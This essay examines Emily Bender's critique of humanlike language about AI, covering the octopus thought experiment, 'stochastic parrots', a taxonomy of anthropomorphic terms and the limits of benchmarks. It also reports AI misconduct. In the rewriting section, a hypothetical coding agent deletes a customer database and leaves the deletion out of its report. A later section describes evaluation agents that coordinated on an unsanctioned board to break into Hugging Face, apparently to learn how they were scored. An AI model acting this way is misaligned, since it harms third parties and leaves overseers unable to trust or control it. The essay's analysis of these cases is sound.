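# Emily Bender's critique of anthropomorphic descriptions of AI in policy debate

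## Why Bender says language models do not understand language

Emily M. Bender is a computational linguist and professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Since 2020 she has argued, in research papers and in a book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, that researchers, companies and journalists describe AI systems in words meant for human minds, and that these words mislead people.

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers build one by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. The user types something, and the program adds a reply piece by piece. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

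Put in order, Bender's case has four steps:

1. Language models process the form of language and have no access to its meaning.
2. Words such as "understand", "know" and "reason" therefore claim more about the systems than anyone has shown.
3. High scores on tests modeled on human abilities do not supply the missing evidence, because a test that measures understanding in a person may measure something else in a machine.
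4. The inflated wording leads the public and policymakers astray about what the systems do and who answers for them.

The claim about form carries much of the weight, and it has drawn the most argument.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender's claim that language models do not understand language comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 were then setting records on language tests, and researchers had begun to write that the models "understood" or "comprehended" text. Bender and Koller thought this confused linguistic form with meaning.

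Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened, a bank account or an imaginary world. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, written as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that e can evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e.

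A listener needs more than dictionaries and grammar to work out what a speaker means. An expression also has a standing meaning s, which stays constant across every occasion of use, and a language such as English supplies a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and standing meanings. The speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent i. The listener reconstructs s, then works out i from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person knows to tuck a hand into their coat, even though no dictionary entry for Napoleon mentions it. Bender and Koller hold that text alone does not contain enough signal for a system to learn either relation.

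Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment that has become the best-known part of the paper. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, O can predict very accurately how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and replies in B's place. O manages small talk because the replies only need to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and sends back praise that B used in similar exchanges. A may well accept this, but only because A supplies all the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing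 useful to offer. Bender and Koller say O would have failed to pass as B at this point if the bear had not eaten A before A noticed the deception.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the plea for help with a bear, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt, in which a survivalist begins to give advice, did little better. Five unselected continuations included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, strapping the sticks to one's chest, and "#YouCanDoIt". In a second appendix they had GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals". It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and that they would argue it was beyond "any pure LM", a prediction that can be tested.

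The argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covers only systems trained solely to predict strings, that is, to guess missing or upcoming characters and words. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from photographs paired with text, from records of interaction, or from datasets in which people have labeled how one sentence relates to another. They say that a model trained only on Java programs cannot learn to execute them, since nothing in the text shows what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which list inputs and expected outputs. Bender and Koller agree that a learner equipped to recognize such tests would have "partial grounding", some link from the symbols to what they are about. They also say that BERT has probably learned an incomplete reflection of meaning.

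Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help, because people keep having new things to communicate and O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This is the weakest step in the paper's argument. It allows only two possibilities, that O grasps meaning or that O uses a giant lookup table, and leaves out a learner that extracts general structure from text and applies it to new cases. Most of the later dispute is about learners of that kind.

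### The parrot and its reader

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the argument to how people interpret a model's output. Much of the paper is about other problems with ever larger models, including energy use and training data too vast to document. In a section on why people take generated text to be meaningful, they write that a language model haphazardly stitches together bits of linguistic form from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance.

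"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that readers create the coherence they find in a language model's text. People in conversation rely on common ground and keep track of what the other person believes and wants. They do the same when they read, even if they don't know who the author is. A language model has no communicative intent, and no model of the world or of the reader's mind lies behind its output, so the reader supplies any implicit meaning.

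Some of these three denials are easier to test against evidence than others. Researchers can partly check whether a language model contains a model of the world by examining its internals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the internal numbers of Llama-2 encode spatial and temporal structure in a simple, linear way. That finding is hard to reconcile with a flat denial. According to the overview, though, this structure comes from predicting text, not from acting in the world or taking part in social life, which some theories of meaning require.

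Bender's account of the reader draws on the ELIZA effect, which the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes as the human tendency to attribute understanding or thought to a computer that outputs fluent language. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist using a short list of rules. It swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" The word "everybody" could trigger a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would stop believing the machine understood. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked excitedly about widening access to therapy.

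Bender traces the impression that language models understand language to how people comprehend it. According to the research she draws on, readers work out what an author with particular beliefs and a particular audience must have been trying to convey by choosing those words, although they commonly suppose that they are just extracting a meaning the words contain. Making sense of language therefore requires imagining a mind behind it. This works well with human authors, but people cannot stop doing it when the text comes from a machine.

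The ELIZA story is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands, but it is not evidence that the impression is false. Anyone could read ELIZA's rules and see how little was there, whereas what a large model contains is in dispute. Bender grants that today's chatbots are more complex, but maintains that "at a fundamental level" they too only manipulate form. That claim has to rest on the argument about training, because the ELIZA story cannot establish it.

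People soon applied the metaphor to humans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. Others asked Bender how they could know that she was not one. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’*, Bender (2024) reports that this question led her to study how talk about AI diminishes people, and that she no longer talks with people who will not take her humanity as a starting point.

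By 2026, two co-authors of the 2021 paper had published clarifications. Bender wrote "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", and Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the original paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, wrote "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". Mitchell's title rejects a common shorthand, since the 2021 paper defined a language model, not AI in general. In *🎯🦜*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) draws on Mitchell's post and goes through the definition line by line. He reads it as a claim about what the generated text is based on, so giving a chatbot access to a live train timetable changes little, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. Of the definition's three denials, he finds the one about the reader's mind hardest to accept, because an industry now tunes these systems to an imagined reader.

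The phrase "stochastic parrot" is also used for a stronger claim, that models only reuse surface patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim. The researchers described invented languages to several models in plain English, with no examples of correct output. They chose rules that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text, so a system relying only on familiar word sequences should tend to give wrong answers. Across 50 outputs per model and rule, performance varied considerably, but at least one model clearly followed each rule, and some outputs matched a complex translation key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues call this proof that some abstraction exists, but do not claim to have found human-equivalent understanding. The results still weaken the claim that models combine words "haphazardly". They also limit how much a reader's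 charitable interpretation can explain, since an exact match with an answer key does not depend on it.

### Objections about meaning and reference

Specialists disagree about whether language models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

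One objection to Bender's argument is that meaning lies in the relations between concepts. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) points out that "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" both mean something, although justice is not an object anyone can point at and no such accordion exists. It also gives the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or exist only as an online record. People would still count it as a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter reaches its destination. Philosophers call these relations to other concepts, such as payment and letters, a concept's conceptual role. Models learn from text written by people who had such concepts, so the text carries traces of these roles, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. If that is right,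 finding out what a model has learned requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its training data alone cannot settle the question. On this view, the octopus in Bender's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance, but may have other parts.

This objection is stronger against the octopus story than against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They tied meaning to communicative intent rather than equating it with reference, the link between a word and a thing. They also allowed for intents about hypothetical worlds, so the tiny accordion is not a counterexample. But the story depends on the octopus being unable to pick out a coconut, and many people use the word "elm" without trouble even though they could not pick out an elm.

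Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the skeptical side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They note that the rules for the word "and" have the same structure as an electronic circuit that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high, so structure does not determine what the symbols are about. This is convincing for a table of ones and zeros, but it is less clear how many rival interpretations would fit the relations among all the words of English.

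The other objection starts from how names work. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke's word refers to Peano, even though his one substantive belief about Peano is wrong, because a chain of earlier uses in his speech community connects the word to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, which the argument that a model receives "only form" overlooks. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled the question. In their view, the answer depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as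 others do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word's history does not settle what a speaker refers to unless the speaker intends to keep to its earlier use. In an example from Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. Similarly, when someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's output has no literal meaning. That conclusion also depends on their premise that a model's internal numbers contain no information about what words stand for, which is hard to assert without argument given the findings on Llama-2.

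Much of Bender's argument would stand even if Mandelkern and Linzen were entirely right. They ask whether the words in a model's output refer. As they note, Bender and Koller ask whether a system can *learn* the relation between form and meaning. A sentence can be about Peano even if nothing in the machine that produced it understands the sentence.

### Images, ratings and proofs

The chatbots of 2026 fall outside the strict scope of the octopus argument because developers now train them on images and human judgments as well as text. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers high scores. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes this procedure and a newer one for mathematics and programming, in which software checks whether an answer is correct and developers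 use the result in training.

Images paired with text are grounding data by Bender and Koller's own account, and automatic checks on programs closely resemble the unit tests for which they made an exception. Bender's 2026 article mentions human ratings as hidden and devalued labor, but does not ask what they might add to the training signal. Applying the 2020 conclusion to these systems therefore requires a further argument. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* begins one in a footnote, which states that steering a model toward certain styles or topics is not communicative intent. It suggests that one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. That criterion applies however the model is trained, but it concerns responsibility, while the octopus thought experiment concerned what a system can learn.

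Kempt and Lavie conclude that the parrot metaphor was apt for early models but has outlived its use. They do not credit newer models with understanding in the demanding philosophical sense. They object that the metaphor leads people to treat "different from human speech" as "worse than human speech", and so to underestimate the systems.

Mathematics poses the strongest challenge to that slide. AI systems have now produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. The prediction about "Three plus five equals" had failed long before then. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill listed complex quantitative reasoning among the things large language models did successfully. The ELIZA effect, in which people imagine a mind behind the text, cannot explain away the proofs, because a computer program checked them.

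Bender and Koller chose arithmetic as their example of a task that requires interpreting language "into an external world". A defender of Bender can reply that mathematics is purely a matter of form, so success at it is not evidence of understanding meaning. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the checker only tests whether the string obeys rules. This reply has some force, since a proof requires no listener or physical object, but classifying arithmetic as form changes the distinction that Bender and Koller drew.

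Bender and Koller had left room for this reply in the case of translation. They wrote that if models trained only on separate collections of text in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. If the same reasoning is applied to every task, no result can count against the claim that systems trained only on form do not learn meaning, because each new success only shows that the task needed nothing but form. The proofs cannot refute the claim in this version, but it also no longer predicts what such a system will fail to do, as the story of the bear was meant to.

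## Which words for AI systems count as anthropomorphizing

A description anthropomorphizes an AI system when it attributes human traits to the system, such as thinking, feeling, communicating or acting on its own. Bender has developed her advice on avoiding such descriptions mostly with Nanna Inie, who studies human-computer interaction at the IT University of Copenhagen.

Describing a system as human is different from designing it to seem human. A chatbot outputs "I'm sorry" because its developer built it to produce sentences in the first person, and a reporter who quotes the words is only reporting the design. A reporter who writes that the chatbot apologized is anthropomorphizing it. Guillaud (2026), in *Désanthropomorphiser l’IA*, treats the two as separate problems, since any writer can change vocabulary but only the companies can stop chatbots from saying "I". He reports that Ben Shneiderman,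 an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls the first-person chatbot a deception. Critics like Shneiderman would prefer something closer to a map application, which gives a route without asking about the purpose of the trip. Amanda Askell, who is responsible for model behavior at Anthropic, replies that tools have no judgment, and that a wrench never objects to what someone is building.

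In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) also object to the design of AI systems, because the chat interface and the pronouns create the illusion of a conversation partner. But their rules for rewriting address how people describe the systems.

### McDermott's G0034

The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a 1976 passage in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. Programmers choose such names to remember what each part is for, and the computer runs the code the same way whatever the name. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has therefore assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised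 calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding.

For McDermott, the name begs the question only "until proven innocent", so a researcher with the evidence could use it. Bender and Inie are stricter. They write that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, and they name no result that would. McDermott's point about naming cannot support this stricter position, which needs Bender's separate argument that a system trained on form has no access to meaning.

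### Eight categories and their substitutes

In *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a 2026 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Inie, Zukerman and Bender sorted the anthropomorphizing language they found in scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts into eight categories. Glessmer summarizes the categories in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. Bender and Inie turned them into a guide for general readers, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026).

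| Category | Anthropomorphizing wording | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | artificial intelligence; speech recognition | probabilistic automation; automatic transcription |
| Products of cognition | the model shows bias; chatbots are good at … | the model reflects bias; chatbots are good for … |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles; a user coaxes it | none, because there is no emotional state to describe |
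| Communication | prompt; answer; chatbot | text input; output; conversation simulator |
| Agent | ChatGPT assisted students; AI agent | the students used ChatGPT; probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
| Human role analogy | tutor; co-creator | a description of the tool and what people use it for |
| Names and pronouns | Claude; who's right? | Anthropic's conversation simulator; is the machine output correct? |
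| Biological metaphors | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

"Artificial intelligence" is first on the list because the term itself implies that the software thinks. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recounts that John McCarthy coined the term in 1955 to win attention and funding for a summer workshop. Bender and Inie still write "the AI industry" because that is the industry's name. They advise naming the particular product or function wherever possible, and concede that "probabilistic automation" doesn't fit everything sold as AI.

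Words for AI failures can also anthropomorphize. Writing that a model "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. "Hallucination" originally meant perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Bender and Inie replace it with "undesirable output", arguing that the software produces true and false sentences in the same way and only readers can tell them apart. Their term is vaguer than necessary, because it also covers insults and leaked passwords. "Invented citation" would be equally free of psychology and would describe the specific error.

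The substitutes vary in quality. "Automatic transcription" is a clear improvement because it describes the input and output. "Data is used in setting model weights" removes the eating metaphor but omits the people who set the weights, although Bender and Inie want to assign agency to people. "Developers use data to set the model's weights" would follow their advice better.

A few of the replacements also contain claims of their own. McDermott's "G0034" implied nothing about whether the loop understood, but "conversation simulator" implies that no real conversation takes place, which is the point in dispute. "Unverified" is false of any agent whose work a person or a proof checker has verified. Bender and Inie like their phrase for AI agents partly because it shortens to "PUSMic", which they call a suitably gross acronym, though they invite better ideas. That makes the phrase a counter-slogan.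 A reporter who wants neutral wording would do better with "software that runs commands generated by a language model".

### Why even "capabilities" is suspect

The taxonomy lists "capabilities" with "skills" among the products of cognition, which only something that thinks can have, although the word can sound harmless because engineers also speak of what a crane or a truck is capable of. Bender and Inie would rather talk about functionalities that serve people's purposes. They also object to "good at" because it suggests that the model has skills, whereas "good for" raises the questions of who is using the model and for what.

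Replacing "good at" with "good for" can matter. A chatbot might be good at medical exam questions, in that it answers most of them correctly, but not good for a frightened patient deciding whether to go to the hospital. "Good at" can lead readers to infer "good for", and the replacement prevents that inference.

But "good for" implies that the system serves somebody's purpose, and security testers also need to describe what a system can do that nobody wants it to do. If a model can escape the closed environment in which its developer is testing it, that fact belongs in a safety report, but it would be odd to write that the model is "good for escaping". The word "capability", used in the sense in which a crane has one, covers this case where "good for" does not.

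### Rewriting one sentence

If a coding agent tidying a company's files deletes a customer database and then generates a status report that lists every change except that one, someone might write, "The agent decided to hide its mistake." Under Bender and Inie's rules, the writer would replace "agent" with the product's name or function and "mistake" with "error". The writer would also avoid "decided", which credits the software with deliberation, and "hide", which credits it with an intention toward a reader. The rewritten version might be: "The company used a coding program to tidy its files. The program deleted a customer database, and the report it generated did not list the deletion."

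Anyone with the logs can check each part of this version, which also names the company that the original left out. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, from Brookings, also argues that writing that a system "decided" blurs who is responsible, whereas naming the company that set up and released the model makes it clearer.

The rewrite loses a claim about a pattern. "Hide" implies that the omission depended on the error, and that the report would have listed a harmless deletion. The rewrite would also be true of a program that cuts off every report after fifty lines. Someone deciding whether to keep using the product needs to know which kind of omission occurred.

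A writer can restore that information without using mental terms: "In repeated tests, the program's reports listed permitted deletions and left out forbidden ones." This is better than both earlier versions, but the writer can say it only if someone ran repeated tests. Without them, the writer did not know that the agent was hiding anything. The rules are most useful here because following them means going back to the evidence, as McDermott wanted.

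### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A real case soon made the rules harder to apply. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days investigating on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days.

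On August 29 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account, in what he called plain English, of three successive "civilizations" of agents that rose and fell over three months. He named two important agents Philip and Alexander. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) lists other wording that drew objections: the agents "felt" time passing, became "giddy with excitement" and committed "self-sacrifice".

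The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Wright (2026) reports in *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* that Seth thought it could distract from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, and lead people to think the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the model "did not want to escape" and blamed the race between laboratories, which rewards pushing ahead at the expense of security. Patel answered that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when "a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

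Bender and Inie's rules work well for some of Patel's language. Wright reports that the agents sent some messages in capital letters, which is more informative than "giddy with excitement". "Civilization" sounds grander than "group" but adds little else. The agents' messages contained the words "collective", "swarm" and "sacrifice", and quoting them is accurate reporting. But the agents' use of these words is weak evidence that the words fit, because developers train these models on text by people who use such words about themselves.

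The rules work less well for METR's findings. The title of METR's report alone contains "reasoning" and "collaboration", both of which Bender and Inie would strike out. The investigators also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answer keys. The rules would exclude "motive" too. A writer could say instead that most of the messages and commands concerned the scoring method, but that only describes their topics. The finding is about what the agents' activity was aimed at, and it suggests that agents that already had the scoring method would have been less likely to attack. Bender and Inie would ask who was using the system and for what. The correct answer is that OpenAI was using the agents to run a security test, which places responsibility where the critics want it but omits the break-in.

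People at the same company took different sides. Hurley notes that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had urged safety researchers to drop words like "suicide" for agents that shut down, while Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher there, warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". Shevlin worried that people who think of the systems only as tools will assume they are more passive and less intelligent than they are.

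### The Associated Press takes a position

The Associated Press Stylebook, which many journalists consult on usage, has advised them since August 2023 to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. Meir announced the guidance for the agency in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The stylebook's X account repeated the advice on September 23, 2026, weeks after the argument over Patel's essay. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, quotes the post: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), the AP told journalists to report instead on a system's function and performance, its makers and the people it might affect.

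Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, answered that AI systems clearly think. He said that a definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems on their own. These are famous open questions in mathematics, and Ball was referring to the claim, which Landymore describes as controversial, that OpenAI's models had solved one of them.

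Rozenshtein has a point about the AP's reason, but the advice can stand without it. An editor can ban "the chatbot understands" because readers take the phrase to mean very different things, without ruling on whether it is true. The AP is also more permissive than Bender and Inie. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent", which describes such systems as designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. Bender and Inie would strike "agent" and object to the idea that the software acts on its own.

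### Mental words without a mind

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends Patel's side on practical grounds. The chess program Stockfish does not think, but "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers". People likewise say that Amazon wants something, even if no individual employee does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals and predicts that it will do what is sensible given them, which doesn't require the system to have an inner life.

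That is a good defense of mental words in general, but Goedecke's evidence that they help predict the behavior of agents is weaker. He says that picturing agents as human-like would explain why they sacrificed themselves when others persuaded them to, worked for the group without immediate benefit, sorted themselves into planners and executors, and sometimes refused to cooperate. But he chose these examples after the behavior had occurred, and a theory that counts both sacrifice and refusal in its favor is hard to disprove. His better evidence is a 2009 essay that arguably anticipated coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents.

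Goedecke adds that anyone who expects a stochastic parrot trained on human text to act like a human already agrees with him. Bender can reject this, because a program that imitates human writing should produce text resembling the messages of people who cooperate, whether or not it understands them. Both views therefore predict much of what happened. Successful prediction is a reason to use the words as tools, but it doesn't help decide whether the program understands.

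Goedecke is more convincing on blame. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could hold OpenAI responsible without showing that interns are mindless. Describing the agents in human terms therefore does not logically excuse the company. Experiments could test whether such descriptions make readers less likely to blame it.

A remaining problem is that audiences miss the "as if" that experts intend. Shevlin, in a reply that Landymore quotes, observed that an AP film review could describe the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. But readers of a film review know that Optimus Prime is fictional, while readers of AI news have no similar shared knowledge from which to infer that a verb isn't meant literally.

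### When avoiding human terms hides something

Refusing to describe AI in human terms can also lead to error. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define anthropomorphic bias as attributing human qualities to language models without justification. The opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, is holding models to human standards without justification and ruling out real competence that differs from human competence. They cite a 2022 essay by Bender as an example of the reasonable effort to restrain anthropomorphism, and warn against countering one bias in a way that reinforces the other.

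One form of this bias is to take every failure as proof that an ability is missing. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as the people or better. Another form, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a success because the machine's method differs from a human's. A program that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, though one that has only memorized a table of sums cannot.

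Millière and Rathkopf also offer a reply to the objection to "capabilities". They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success on a task under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge, skill or thought. Researchers can use this definition to say that a model has an ability that a particular test failed to bring out, which is hard to say in Bender and Inie's vocabulary of uses and outputs.

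Even when a speaker defines a term carefully, other people may hear its everyday meaning. LaCroix and colleagues call a term strategically polysemous when it has a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one, and speakers benefit from having both. They use "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", for the practice of evoking the everyday meaning and retreating to the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularized "chain of thought", a method in which models write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

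"Agent" similarly has two senses. LaCroix and colleagues write that an agentic system is, in practice, a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google describes its agents as pursuing goals, reasoning and having a level of autonomy. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history, but object to the drift between the two senses.

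The charge that a term misleads people does not require an intent to deceive, only a foreseeable misunderstanding and incentives that reward it. This makes the charge easy to bring against almost any technical term with an everyday meaning, so it needs evidence that an audience drew the wrong conclusion and that the speaker gained from it. The title of the paper by Wei and colleagues at least omits a caveat that appears in the body, and the title is the line most people read. A headline could likewise use "competence" without the definition Millière and Rathkopf give it.

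## What benchmarks and human-ability scales can show

The evidence for a claim about what an AI system can do is usually a test score, however carefully people word the claim. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark can give consistent scores without measuring the ability in its title, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and still be a poor measure of fitness.

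### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, think some of the field's best-known benchmarks are presented as tests of general abilities, such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding", but cover a limited set of tasks chosen without much of a plan. They compare these benchmarks to the museum in the 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook that gave the paper its title. The museum is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world, and the monster Grover walks through rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. When he thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

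Researchers claimed less for earlier benchmarks. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began competing on shared datasets, using tests close to the job they wanted the computer to do. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs from 2009, was more ambitious. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Its categories came from twelve branches of WordNet, an existing database of English words, and range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Later researchers found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures, even for a word like "spice".

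GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, followed in 2018. Its creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether systems still had room to improve. Every task is in English and requires the system to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. None covers pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally say.

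Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset, however large, can measure general ability. They argue that knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, but understanding a text also takes knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Every dataset also reflects the outlook of the people who made it.

A finite set of tasks can support a broad conclusion if it is a fair sample, just as a poll of a thousand people can describe a whole country. Pollsters know which population their sample came from, but nobody has a list of the tasks that make up "language understanding", so nobody can check whether the GLUE benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of them. This sampling problem is the stronger part of the argument, and it doesn't apply to narrower tests. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as analyzing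 a system's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

### Half a point on SuperGLUE

Systems soon caught up with people on the GLUE benchmark, and *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a harder set of tasks to replace it. The best system tested scored nearly 20 points below people on average, and the paper predicted that the gaps would be hard to close. Microsoft's DeBERTa model closed the average gap in less than two years. An updated version of *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that, as of January 6, 2021, a single model averaged 89.9 and several models combined averaged 90.3, while people averaged 89.8.

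The table breaks down the scores of the combined models. Where SuperGLUE uses two metrics for a task, the table shows their mean, which counts toward the overall average.

| Task | What it asks for | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | judge whether a speaker is committed to a statement | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
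| COPA | pick the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | fill in a name missing from a statement about a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | judge whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
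| WSC | work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

DeBERTa scored higher than people on three tasks and lower on five. Its overall lead came from MultiRC. Without that task, people were ahead by 93.1 to 92.3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that the average did not mean AI had passed people on every task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the result using each score as a fraction of the human score, and included two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. DeBERTa then averaged 0.989, just below the human level of 1.

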